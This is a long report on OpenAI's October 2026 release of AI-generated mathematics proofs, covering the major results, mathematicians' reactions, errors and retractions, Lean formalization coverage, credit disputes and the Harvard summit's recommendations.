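A Kakeya set contains a segment of length 1 in every direction. Abram Besicovitch showed about a century ago that such a set in the plane can have zero area. The Kakeya conjecture is that every Kakeya set still has the full dimension of the space around it. Roughly, if one covers the set with small cubes and then halves their side, the number of cubes needed must grow almost as fast as for a solid region, which is about 16-fold per halving in four dimensions. The best earlier lower bound on the dimension in four-dimensional space was 3.059, which guarantees only about 8.3-fold growth.

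Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture in 2025, and Wang received a Fields Medal in 2026 largely for this work, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The October release contains two further theorems. One shows that Kakeya sets in four-dimensional space have the full dimension, 4. The other strengthens Wang and Zahl's theorem by limiting how heavily thin tubes in different directions can overlap. Both are partial results on the general problem, which remains open in five dimensions and above.

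The three-dimensional proof starts by assuming that the desired bound fails. It then considers the best bound that does hold, as a function of how closely the tubes cluster. This function has a slope at almost every point, and its slopes determine the shape of the worst possible arrangement of tubes. In that arrangement, certain features of the tubes would have to depend on one another more strongly than an inequality from information theory allows.

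In four dimensions, the model measures how well quadratic formulas can describe the lines within a region. If the theorem were false, there would be a worst arrangement with a best possible description, but the proof constructs a better description in each of three cases, which is a contradiction. The two manuscripts have 97 and 175 pages and are not formalized. They take many limits in a particular order, and a mistake in that order would be easy to miss.

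### Mathematical physics: the Haldane gap

In 1983 Duncan Haldane predicted an unexpected difference between two kinds of quantum magnet. He modelled them as chains of atoms that each act like a tiny magnet, with neighbours that tend to point in opposite directions. The strength of each magnet is its spin, which can be a whole number or a half-integer such as 1/2. Haldane predicted that chains with whole-number spin have an energy gap, which means that lifting the chain out of its lowest energy state takes at least a fixed amount of energy, however long the chain is. For half-integer spin, that amount shrinks to zero as the chain grows.

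Ian Affleck, Tom Kennedy, Elliott Lieb and Hal Tasaki proved in the 1980s that a modified spin-1 chain has a gap. Strong numerical evidence put the gap in Haldane's own model at about 0.41 in the usual units, but nobody had proved it existed. OpenAI's internal model proved that a gap exists for spin-1 rings with an even number of atoms, starting at 60. Its lower bound is about 0.00048, or 0.0038 for rings of at least 2,304 atoms. The result is partial because it doesn't cover odd rings or other whole-number spins, and the bound is far below the numerical estimate.

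The proof tracks purity, the sum of the squares of a list of probabilities. A purity close to 1 means that one state has nearly all the probability. For example, two states with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 have purity 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives about 0.988 and 0.012, which raises the purity to about 0.976.

At a given temperature, each energy state of the ring has a probability, and squaring these probabilities has the same effect as halving the temperature. The ring's properties can also be calculated by going around it atom by atom instead of adding up energy states. This gives a second list of probabilities, and squaring those has the same effect as doubling the ring's length. The model found exact equations that connect the purities of the two lists, where a list's purity is the sum of its squared probabilities. If both purities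 are high enough for one short ring at one temperature, alternating between the two kinds of squaring shows that they stay high for longer and colder rings. The lowest energy state must therefore be unique and lie a fixed distance below the next one.

The starting values come from computer calculations for rings of up to 12 atoms. OpenAI published a program to check the calculations but no Lean proof of the theorem.

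### Sauer's foliations in results 207 and 335

The technique that Roman Sauer recognized in results 207 and 335 replaces a manifold with an object from ergodic theory. His comment in *Proofs and Prompts* does not name the two problems, but results with nearby numbers give a rough idea of their fields. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists 205 and 210 under representation theory, a branch of algebra, and result 340 concerns the geometry of mechanics.

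The technique starts by unrolling a manifold into its universal cover, in which no closed path goes around a hole. For example, the universal cover of a circle is an infinite line. Unrolling makes many arguments easier because going around a hole no longer brings a path back near its start. But the cover is often infinite, so unrolling loses the manifold's volume.

Sauer's construction keeps both advantages. For a circle with circumference 1, it adds a second circle that turns by an irrational fraction of a full turn each time one goes around the first. Together they form a torus, the surface of a ring, on which each path winds around forever without closing up. These paths are the leaves of a foliation. Each leaf is an infinite line, like the universal cover, but the torus has area 1, equal to the circumference of the original circle.

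Cutting a circle into segments requires at least one segment, however long the segments may be. On the torus, one can cut every leaf into segments of length about N. The set of cutting points then has size about 1/N, so the number of segments per unit of the original circle can be as small as one likes. Winding the circle around itself N times and dividing the number of segments by N gives the same answer. For a more complicated manifold, there may be no suitable finite winding, but there is always a foliated object, built from a probability space on which the loops of the manifold act without changing probabilities. The leaves must vary measurably from one to the next, but they need not fit together smoothly.

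Sabine Braun and Sauer applied this method to macroscopic scalar curvature, which measures a manifold's curvature by the volume of balls in its universal cover. If those volumes are not too large, the manifold's total volume limits how many simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles, are needed to build it in this averaged sense. If the universal cover also has no holes of any dimension, the total volume limits averaged counts of the manifold's own holes. Hannah Alpert later extended their work.

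The first limit is geometric, while the second concerns a number that one can also calculate algebraically from the manifold's group of loops. This probably explains how such different problems can share a technique. A geometric problem may already involve a manifold, and a problem about a group can often be translated into one about a space whose loops form that group. The foliated object is useful in either case if the answer depends on an average per unit of volume.

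### Borrowed tools, computations and new constructions

Ergodic theory also appears in the proof that five colours aren't enough to colour the plane so that points at distance 1 differ in colour. Edward Nelson asked for the smallest possible number of colours in 1950, and since 2018 the answer had been known to be 5, 6 or 7. The internal model excluded 5, so this too is a partial result. A colouring can be so irregular that its colour classes have no well-defined area, which makes averages useless. The model proved that if a colouring with k colours exists, so does one with well-defined areas and almost no violations of the distance rule. It then ruled out five colours by studying averages, without the large networks of points that researchers had used in 2018. OpenAI formalized the theorem.

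The most common pattern in these proofs is the use of a known tool in a field where it is unfamiliar. The proof about Thompson's group uses a function from the study of infinite-dimensional spaces, and the Kakeya proof borrows from information theory. Xie finds the same pattern elsewhere in the release. For example, a proof about the volumes of convex bodies uses a 2019 construction from probability, and a proof about prime factors uses a theorem on simple electronic circuits. Sauer's surprise at seeing his technique twice also fits this pattern. The pattern may arise because the model was trained on work from many fields.

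Long computations are less common. The Haldane gap result and a result on sets of measurements in six-dimensional quantum systems depend on them. For the latter, a program ran for about 75 minutes and covered all the possibilities with 249,878 small balls. The Kakeya manuscripts are long because of their arguments, not computer calculations.

Many proofs contain new constructions, such as the rule for unlinked points in the counterexample to Hadwiger's conjecture, but these were usually made for one problem. Xie found no new general theory in the 38 results, though the survey favours famous conjectures and leaves out most improvements to existing bounds. Some constructions may also be less new than they seem. The Kakeya manuscripts, for example, do not cite related work by Rios and Sawyer.

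The counterexamples are unlike those Timothy Gowers imagined a machine finding by trial and error. Another one disproves Irving Kaplansky's conjecture about groups in which repeatedly multiplying an element by itself never gives the identity, unless the element is the identity. Kaplansky expected the product of two nonzero sums of elements of such a group never to be zero. The model's proof obtains a group with 8,258 generators from a random network of at least e^300,000 points. No computer could search through such networks, so the model had to prove that a suitable one exists. It arranged for every term in the product to appear an even number of times, which makes the product zero modulo 2. The network only has to be random enough to keep the two sums from being zero.

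*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* compares human and AI proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. It cites earlier findings that AI proofs are wordy, combine different fields and tend to use algebraic procedures rather than geometric insight.

The October proofs only partly match the description in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026). They do combine fields, and several are very long. But the argument for Thompson's group is only five pages long, and the proof in nine dimensions depends on a geometric picture of perpendicular lines.

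## Which results mathematicians judged significant and which routine

Mathematicians judged the October results by at least four criteria: how famous the problem was, what else follows from the answer, whether the proof contains a new idea, and whether people can learn from reading it. A theorem can do well on one and badly on another, so specialists who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether a result is historic or unoriginal. Leech and colleagues therefore rate significance, originality, follow-up work and practicality separately. They place at least three results at "Fields Medal level" in theoretical interest.

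The age and fame of a problem do not reliably predict the consequences of solving it. Borsuk's conjecture dates from 1933, but mathematicians had known since 1993 that it fails in high dimensions, and the October result only lowers the smallest known dimension of a counterexample from 64 to 9. Proving the newer Unique Games Conjecture, posed in 2002, turned many conditional results into theorems.

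The size of an improvement is also a poor guide to its importance. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists an algorithm for Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. A method from 1974 takes about 2^(0.5n) steps, and the internal model's algorithm takes about 2^(0.49n). For 100 numbers the gain is only a factor of two, but computer scientists had tried for decades to get the exponent below one half.

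Specialists gave little weight to practical use when judging the results. On 9 October Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of them. He thought people who kept raising this as an objection misunderstood how mathematics progresses, and he expected some applications once mathematicians understood the new ideas.

### The quasi-Riemann theorem

Mathematicians gave some of their strongest praise to the theorem that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that for a human it would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). Tim Santens wrote on Proofs and Prompts that he had considered such a result "complete science fiction". Jared Duker Lichtman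 of Stanford University told Quanta Magazine that it was AI's most significant achievement in mathematics so far, "by quite a margin".

Frank Calegari, the number theorist who writes the Persiflage blog, published a digest of some of the October results on 8 October. Leech and colleagues quote his view that the theorem goes a long way towards the Riemann hypothesis, and that nobody had expected a proof of it that didn't also settle the full hypothesis.

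The theorem also rates highly for its consequences, which Maksym Radziwiłł called "staggering". Opinions of the method were more mixed. On originality, Leech and colleagues quote AcerFur, a reader on X, who found "nothing much". The proof uses techniques from Alexander Dunn, as his university, Georgia Tech, reported in *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*. Dunn described the proof as a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas. He and Radziwiłł had published their work on cubic Gauss sums in 2021, and in the following five years no specialist combined it with the other ingredients. AcerFur's comment is fair if it means that the proof introduces no new concept, but the proof was not easy for an expert to find.

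People have also learned from the proof. By 19 October, Quanta Magazine had reported that human experts had unpacked it, unlike other recent AI proofs. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) keeps the original formulas and uses the theorem to strengthen its own argument. Knowing that no zero lies above 7/8 allows a better choice of one parameter, which lowers the limit slightly. The step can then be repeated from the new limit. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) contains a similar step, although its limits all stay above 0.87.

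A third paper, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026), followed in November. It uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are fractions, while OpenAI's theorem uses a system containing the square root of −3. Its limit of 599/600 is much weaker than 7/8, but the paper indicates that the approach does not depend on one particular number system. Its author had the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first version of the proof, and the author then improved it. The same model helped search for better bounds in *Improved zero-free half-planes*. These papers are therefore good evidence that people can rework the proof with AI's help, but weaker evidence that they can do so alone.

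Other researchers can use the theorem without reading its proof. *A conditional bound $\Lambda\le0.13963$ for the de Bruijn--Newman constant* (2026) gives a new upper bound for Λ, a number that equals zero exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. The best unconditional bound was 0.2. The paper lowers it to 0.13963 by assuming that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8, and states that it examined neither OpenAI's proof nor the Lean version. Because the assumption is part of the paper's own theorem, that theorem would have remained correct even if OpenAI's proof had failed.

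### The Unique Games proof

Dana Moshkovitz found the central construction of the Unique Games proof entirely new and the paper nearly unreadable, which was almost the opposite of the common view of the quasi-Riemann proof. In text messages that her husband, Aaronson, published, she called the construction "alien craziness" and described the paper as something a person on psychedelics might have written.

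Moshkovitz complained that the paper names earlier work without explaining why it applies despite known impossibility results, and that many of its citations are irrelevant or confusing. A reader needs precise statements of two properties of the construction: correct solutions pass the test, and bad ones fail. When she asked GPT-6 Astra for these statements, it had to combine claims from all over the paper. She concluded that nobody could read the paper without help from AI.

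Moshkovitz still thought mathematicians had a lot to learn from the proof. She also suspected there might be a more natural one based on the half-space code, which encodes a direction by recording which points lie on one side of a plane. Specialists might learn more from such a proof than from the first, although it would not solve another open problem. No one disputed the theorem's importance. Many specialists had doubted the conjecture, though Moshkovitz had not, so the answer itself was also informative.

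### Results that specialists expected

Specialists could call a result routine because they had expected the answer, were close to a proof themselves, or thought the remaining gap was small. Aaronson called all 372 results "huge", but in his comments on individual problems he clearly treated some as more significant than others.

He wrote that the truth of L = BPL was "never in serious doubt". Complexity theorists therefore learned little from the answer, and most of the value lies in how the proof works. The result still did not feel routine to Omer Reingold, who had proved an important special case in 2005. He joked to Aaronson that he had said nothing when AI came for Navier–Stokes, but realized things were serious when it came for L = BPL.

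Aaronson's colleagues were already close to solving the parity problem when the internal model found a proof. The parity of a string of bits is odd if the string has an odd number of ones. In the 1980s, computer scientists proved that ordinary circuits with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity for long strings without an enormous number of gates. The open question was whether quantum circuits of a corresponding type could do better. Given the earlier theorem, it was natural to guess that they could not.

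Another problem on Aaronson's list was how large an advantage quantum algorithms can have over randomized ones in reading a function's input. When he took it up in 1998, researchers knew only that the best exponent was between 2 and 6. By 2026 they had narrowed the range to between 3 and 4, and the October result gives almost 4. Aaronson said it "finally closes that story", though most of the narrowing had happened before October.

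In group theory, Xiaolei Wu described the disproof of the Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture as "not so surprising, perhaps, but how?" The conjecture concerns two measures of a group's dimension. The first is the smallest dimension of a space whose loops form the group and whose universal cover has no holes. The second is algebraic and is never larger than the first. Work that Samuel Eilenberg and Tudor Ganea began in 1957 showed that the two are always equal, except possibly when the first is 3 and the second is 2. The conjecture was that this exception never occurs.

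Mladen Bestvina and Noel Brady proved in 1997 that the Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture and J. H. C. Whitehead's conjecture could not both be true. Anyone who believed Whitehead's conjecture therefore had reason to expect a counterexample to the other. This may be why the answer did not surprise Wu, though he wanted to know the method. He also noted, with apparent relief, that Whitehead's conjecture had not been disproved.

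Some other October results extend partial answers that mathematicians already had. The periodic tiling conjecture was that if shifted copies of a single shape can fill space, they can also do so in a regularly repeating pattern. Rachel Greenfeld and Terence Tao had already disproved the general conjecture in 2022 with a counterexample in very high dimensions. The October release has a counterexample in three dimensions, which is much easier to picture.

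By contrast, the positive answer to Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg's oracle problem surprised most specialists. Aaronson thought it could have implications for decoding black hole radiation if there were an efficient way to construct the oracle, but the paper does not give one.

Wu reports that some people on his social media feeds were still claiming that the solved problems in their fields were not very important, but he doesn't name the people or the problems, so these broader dismissals are hard to assess. Most public comment was about a few dozen famous questions. Many of the other results may be of the kind Calegari had in mind in August, good enough for a reasonable journal but not a great one, though the lack of comment on them is weak evidence for this.

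### The reactions on Proofs and Prompts

*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* is the largest collection of mathematicians' early responses. The hosts of Proofs and Prompts, a blog about mathematics and AI, posted it on 8 October, two days after the release. They invited short contributions by email to get a snapshot of the community's "gut feeling", and planned to keep the page open for another week. Contributors signed only their names, omitting affiliation and career stage, because the hosts wanted to make clear that everybody was in the same position.

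Some mathematicians reacted with admiration. Roman Sauer called the two solutions that use his technique "deeply creative" and concluded that mathematicians must radically expand their view of what a mathematician does. Santens found the results almost unbelievable and expected mathematics to change massively. Wu at first thought the file of group theory results looked unreal because it contained almost all the major open problems in his field. He had expected this to happen, but perhaps a year later.

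Wu was especially struck by the Boone–Higman conjecture. The conjecture is that a group has an algorithm for deciding whether two products of its generators are equal exactly when the group fits inside a simple group with a finite description. A simple group is one that cannot be broken down into a smaller normal subgroup and a smaller quotient group. The internal model proved the conjecture and showed that the larger group can also satisfy a stronger finiteness condition, which the conjecture did not require.

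Other contributors were less happy. Nicholas Williams welcomed the new facts but was sad that solving problems might no longer distinguish mathematicians. He pointed out that mathematicians also have to work out which conjectures are worth making. Henry Bradford felt disoriented and worried that talented young people would lose the incentive to spend years learning the subject.

Henry Wilton cared about at least thirteen of the problems, including the Cannon conjecture, which connects certain groups with three-dimensional geometry. He was very critical of the release, writing that if OpenAI had wanted to destroy the mathematical community, this would have been "a great way to go about it". He had not studied any of the solutions in detail, but after a quick look, the quality of the writing seemed to him to vary wildly.

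The collection is not evidence of what share of mathematicians held each view, because the contributors volunteered. People with strong feelings, or whose own problems had been solved, were probably more likely to write. Three of the first six, Sauer, Wu and Wilton, work on groups or manifolds, areas in which the release was unusually strong. The collection omits affiliations, so it is harder for an outsider to tell whether a comment comes from a specialist. Contributors had only two or three days, too little time to read most of the proofs, so their reactions are mainly about the problems rather than the methods.

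### The dispute over unread proofs

On 7 October Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. Some mathematicians saw this as a reason to doubt that the release had added much to mathematics. They saw a proof as a means to understanding, and reaching that understanding would still take a great deal of work from people who had not asked to do it.

Wilton gave the most detailed version of this argument. He expected that checking and digesting the solutions would take months. He described open problems as a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries and that gave the field structure, long-term goals and a measure of progress. A company that solves hundreds of them at once, he argued, uses up much of that resource before anybody has learned from the solutions. He also objected that OpenAI named no authors and submitted nothing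 to journals, and that its models had learned from papers mathematicians had made available for free.

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) went further. AHM's *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026) had announced the group in September and said it aimed to protect mathematics and mathematicians from AI companies. Members promise not to work for such companies or publish AI-generated text. They can also join an "AI-free caucus", whose members don't use AI models in research. AHM's *Members* listed 808 people in early October, 532 of them in the caucus. The membership was about a tenth of the number who had endorsed the declaration by Fields Medal winners in September, though joining AHM requires a much larger commitment.

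AHM condemned the release the day after it appeared (*Statements*, 2026). "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it wrote. It rejected the claim that the release advances mathematics and called the publication of over 700 files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship. It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and accused the company of ignoring AGMAI's request that companies stop testing advanced problems on internal models.

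Aaronson replied two days later that AHM's members spoke only for themselves. He made fun of the sentence about not asking by imagining that the mathematician G. H. Hardy had asked Ramanujan who wanted all his bizarre new identities. He also gave three arguments against the position that nobody should use AI to solve mathematicians' problems:

- It offers no reason why holding back would benefit the public, as opposed to the careers of some mathematicians.
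- It violates the principle that anybody may try to solve a mathematical problem, even a hated corporation.
- Nobody could enforce it once ordinary subscribers have access to models this capable.

These arguments are convincing against a ban on solving problems, but not against the complaint that OpenAI released hundreds of difficult manuscripts at once and left much of the work of understanding them to others. Aaronson partly shares that concern. He wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better, and he sees future applications as another reason to keep human understanding central.

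AHM's claim that the release did not advance mathematics is too strong. Researchers who know that the Unique Games Conjecture is true can stop looking for certain algorithms, even if they have not read the proof. Several follow-up papers to the quasi-Riemann proof had appeared by November. The claim is more plausible for unformalized results that no specialist has studied, because mathematicians can neither rely on them nor easily learn from them.

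The argument resumed in November, this time over a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Levent Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Calegari disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), asking whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He wrote that in the past a proof could exist only if its author understood it, but that this is no longer true. He used Daniel Litt's comparison with the Library of Babel, an imaginary library of every possible book, in which Alpöge had found a book containing a proof and taken it off the shelf. After a reader objected, Calegari agreed that the comparison understated Alpöge's role and admitted that he did not know how to judge the achievement.

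A commenter on Calegari's post pointed out that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups although nobody understands the entire proof. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because the contributors to that proof understood the parts they wrote, whereas Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of his own proof.

Students at the California Institute of Technology changed a planned AI event to put understanding first. Their "Mathathon" was going to have 100 teams use AI to solve open conjectures, but about 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against it. After talks between the two sides, the organizers switched to finding new proofs of old theorems, according to Quanta Magazine. One proof on the list of candidates fills an entire 1963 issue of a journal, more than 250 pages. The teams would have 40 hours, and some would then spend two months revising their results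 with mentors.

### Verdicts that changed after October

Lichtman called the quasi-Riemann theorem the most significant achievement so far, but a month later Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis surpassed it. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner on 19 November, the day before the proof appeared, at which somebody asked whether AI would still need several years to prove the full hypothesis. Aaronson advised against being sure of that, since AI had already confined the zeros to within 3/8 of the critical line.

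The full hypothesis implies that Λ is zero, so the new bound of 0.13963 was soon obsolete too. For the zeta function, the quasi-Riemann theorem now matters mainly for its method. The method may have become more valuable, because specialists can read the theorem's 199 pages, while nobody can yet read the whole proof of the full hypothesis.

Calegari's opinion of AI mathematics has risen. On 2 August he responded to OpenAI's first ten results with a post called "Look at everything that OpenAI failed to prove". In late November his first reaction to the Riemann hypothesis was that a new dawn of mathematics had arrived, though he still told students that understanding is the goal.

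Mathematicians also have reason to rate the October result on matrix multiplication more highly than they did at first. The exponent of 9/4 was a large improvement on the previous record, but it looked as if others might lower it further, and many computer scientists were confident that the true exponent was 2. On 24 November OpenAI proved that no method can have an exponent below 9/4, so the October exponent is the best possible. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson wrote that the lower bound shocked him even more than the answer did. He had never expected a proof that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than a proof that P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

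The permanent of a square table is like the determinant but with only plus signs, so for a two-by-two table it is ad + bc instead of ad − bc. In October the internal model showed that writing the permanent of an n-by-n table as a determinant requires a table whose side is at least a constant times n³. That result lost some of its importance on 23 November, when Anthropic, and later the same day OpenAI, proved Leslie Valiant's conjecture that no circuits of polynomial size can compute the permanent. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound on the circuit size as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c.

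Since small circuits can compute determinants, the side of the larger table must exceed every fixed power of n, including n³, once n is large enough. Anthropic's bound is n to the power c(log n)^(1/3). If c is 1, that exponent passes 3 only when n is above about 5 × 10¹¹, so the October bound may still be better for smaller tables.

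## Corrections, checking and later work up to December 2026

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within 24 hours of publishing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October another 14 had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues consider this normal in research mathematics. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, had a gap that took him and Richard Taylor about a year to close.

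The 17 manuscripts found to be faulty in the first four days make up 2.4% of the release. The true share is probably higher, because most of the proofs had hardly any readers by then.

### The sign error

One sign error caused all three withdrawals. It invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

One of the three, *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*, dealt with a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations. Topologists sort the lower-dimensional pieces inside such a shape into classes according to how they wrap around any holes it has. Some classes come from pieces that are also defined by polynomial equations, and these classes all pass a certain test involving integrals. William Hodge conjectured the converse, that every class that passes the test comes from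 a combination of such pieces.

In the 1970s André Weil drew attention to certain classes on abelian varieties with extra symmetry. These classes pass the test, but nobody could find the polynomial pieces behind them, and Weil suggested looking among them for a counterexample to Hodge's conjecture. In 2025 Eyal Markman proved that the pieces exist for all of Weil's classes in dimension four, and for those in dimension six on "split" varieties, which meet an additional condition. The withdrawn manuscript was about split varieties in dimension eight.

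Many sign errors are harmless, but rewording can't fix a proof that needs two equal quantities to cancel when they actually add. Lean would have rejected the faulty step, so OpenAI can't have had a complete formal version of that proof.

The manuscript on Weil classes is dated 18 September, three days before OpenAI announced that the model had resolved more than 100 open problems, so OpenAI probably had the faulty proof when it counted them. It may have left the result out because the manuscript claimed to prove only a special case of the Hodge conjecture. If it included the result, at least one of the announced solutions was wrong.

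The withdrawals reduce the total of 372 results by at most three, and possibly by fewer, because one result can have several manuscripts. The withdrawals also show how quickly a mistake can spread through papers that depend on one another. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions faces the same risk.

### How much of the release is formalized

On 10 October, Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. People have cited this figure both as a share of the 372 results, which would be about 156 results, and as a share of the manuscripts, which would be about 300 manuscripts.

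The share of manuscripts better fits the other available count, which comes from the Xena blog. The blog counted 290 theorems with Lean code, equal to 40% of the 722 manuscripts but 78% of the 372 results. Both readings could be roughly right, because the results have nearly two manuscripts each on average, so 156 fully formalized results would account for about 300 manuscripts.

Xena also found that the Lean code for about 38 of the 290 theorems does not state the paper's main theorem. Assuming one theorem per manuscript, that leaves about 252 manuscripts, or 35% of the release, with a main theorem that Lean has checked.

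Both percentages describe the release in early October. OpenAI promised to add formalizations as it obtained them, so the share is probably higher now.

Counting by result instead of by manuscript can make the Lean coverage look more complete. The *OpenAI Math Collection*, a catalogue on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, gives a Lean badge to each result that has a formalization in the repository. A result with three papers gets a badge even if Lean has checked only one of them.

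### Comparing formal statements with the original problems

According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements in the release match the original problems. Software can check a formal proof automatically, but people have to compare its statement with the original problem, and that takes much longer.

Anyone with a suitable computer can do the automatic part of the checking, which is compiling the code and looking for gaps. The GitHub user davegoldblatt has replicated the formal proof of the quasi-Riemann theorem in the repository *openai-zeta-proof-check*.

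A person has to check that the final statement matches the original question. Borsuk's conjecture, for example, is about bounded sets, but Mathlib, Lean's shared library, defines the diameter of every unbounded set as 0. If a formal version left out the word "bounded", all of nine-dimensional space would be a counterexample, because no piece of it could have a diameter below 0. Lean would accept the proof, even though it wouldn't answer Borsuk's question.

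How much a person must read to check a formal proof depends on how much of the theorem's statement is already in Mathlib. The statement of the quasi-Riemann theorem is easy to check because Mathlib already defines the zeta function. This also helps explain why volunteers could certify the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day, despite its 17 million lines. Statements about objects that Mathlib lacks take longer to check, because any of the new definitions could contain an error.

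A larger library would therefore make future releases easier to check. On 16 October a group of mathematicians published the essay *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. A week later, a summit at Harvard recommended that experts in each subject guide the building of reusable formal libraries. Experts are more likely than a programmer or a model to notice a slightly wrong definition.

### Credit for earlier work

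A computer check cannot show whether a proof credits the people whose ideas it uses. This became an issue with a proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory that OpenAI released on 26 October.

The "pure" form of the theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force without the quarks they act on. Physicists often study it by replacing space and time with a grid of points, on which every quantity is well defined. Nobody had proved that a consistent theory remains in four dimensions when the grid spacing shrinks to zero. The Millennium Prize problem requires proof that the theory exists and that it has a "mass gap", which means that every state other than empty space has at least some fixed amount of energy. Duncan Haldane predicted a similar gap for chains of magnets.

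OpenAI's computer-checked proof establishes that the theory exists. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the mass gap was still unproved in late November.

A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. This is more serious than leaving out a related paper, because a reader who doesn't know the earlier work could credit the wrong source with much of the achievement, and would also miss explanations people wrote for human readers.

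The October manuscripts on the Kakeya conjecture and on matrix multiplication had also left out related work.

OpenAI had promised better citations in future releases, and the Yang–Mills proof came out only 20 days later. The committee's finding suggests that OpenAI had not yet fixed its citations, even for a result it knew many experts would read.

Other cases concern priority. Dor Minzer and two students rushed out their theorem on 4-to-1 games three weeks before OpenAI published a stronger one for 2-to-1 games. Their claim to their own theorem is clear, but it may now count for less on a job application. Whether a stronger result should reduce the credit for earlier work in this way was one of the questions the Harvard summit tried to answer.

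### What the Harvard summit recommended

Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. Their recommendations in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) are mostly for mathematics departments and funding agencies, whereas AGMAI had addressed its own to AI companies.

The biggest change would be to how mathematicians receive credit, most of which has long gone to whoever proves a theorem first. The summit recommended moving away from this, particularly where somebody can get the proof from an AI tool with relatively little work. It said departments should give more weight to asking good questions, writing clear explanations, formalizing proofs and maintaining shared resources. Turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics would count as an important contribution.

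The summit's participants also want departments to value independent proofs and partial progress that overlap with AI results. This would help people like Minzer's students. A hiring committee wants to know whether a candidate can do difficult mathematics, and a long proof is good evidence of this even if a model proved something stronger the same month.

Departments may also consider accepting research statements that don't mention future plans. Research statements are a standard part of job applications in mathematics, but they have become hard to write because a model could solve the central problem of a five-year plan before the candidate starts work.

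Under the summit's citation rule, a new explanation of a proof should cite earlier explanations, while a paper that only uses a theorem should cite whichever references will help the reader most. Papers that use the Unique Games Conjecture could eventually cite a specialist's clear account instead of OpenAI's manuscript, which Dana Moshkovitz found nearly unreadable. The rule would reward people for explaining AI proofs, but it could also make the origin of an idea harder to trace, which was the committee's complaint about the Yang–Mills proof.

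The summit suggested that large groups of authors list who did what, as laboratory scientists do. Where the roles are not clearly separate, the authors should together understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims. Harvard CMSA adds that neither formal nor AI checking replaces this responsibility. OpenAI's October manuscripts fall short of this standard because they have no named authors. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder case, since Levent Alpöge put his name to it but has not mastered large parts of the argument.

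Other recommendations deal with conditions in the profession. The summit called for:

- connected repositories of mathematics, including some for AI-generated results
- priority for students and early-career mathematicians in training and funding
- lasting partnerships with AI companies, under the guidance of mathematicians
- continued opportunities to contribute to mathematics without AI tools

The partnerships would be hard to reconcile with the view of the Association for Human Mathematics that mathematicians should stop working with OpenAI altogether.

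One weakness of emphasizing explanation is that language models can write explanations too, and several of the people who have studied the October proofs relied on them. If models become good at this, departments will have the same difficulty judging explanations that they now have judging theorems. The summit's advice also means more work for the people judging, since reading an explanation closely takes longer than counting papers. The report says many of the changes may temporarily increase the burden on faculty.

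### Follow-up papers, guides and events

Much of the research building on the October release concerns the quasi-Riemann theorem. Within weeks other mathematicians had improved its limit, extended it to other number fields and used it as an assumption in new theorems. Its proof combines familiar methods, so specialists could start modifying it almost at once. The Unique Games proof uses a construction that was new even to experts, which may be one reason they have been slower to rework it.

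On some problems, AI companies went further than the October results before people had time to build on them. In November, OpenAI replaced its own bound for the Fourier transform with an almost exact answer and proved that its exponent for matrix multiplication is the best possible.

Several people wrote guides for readers unsure where to start. By 7 October the *OpenAI Math Collection* had sorted 103 of the results, with 188 papers, by subject. It lists 40 results in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics, so these fields make up about 11% and 10% of the release. The other 26 are a selection from logic, quantum computing, probability and several other subjects. The average number of papers per result ranges from about 1.4 in combinatorics to 2.5 in the selection.

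When OpenAI promised on 6 October to fund workshops and conferences on major AI results, it gave no dates or amounts.

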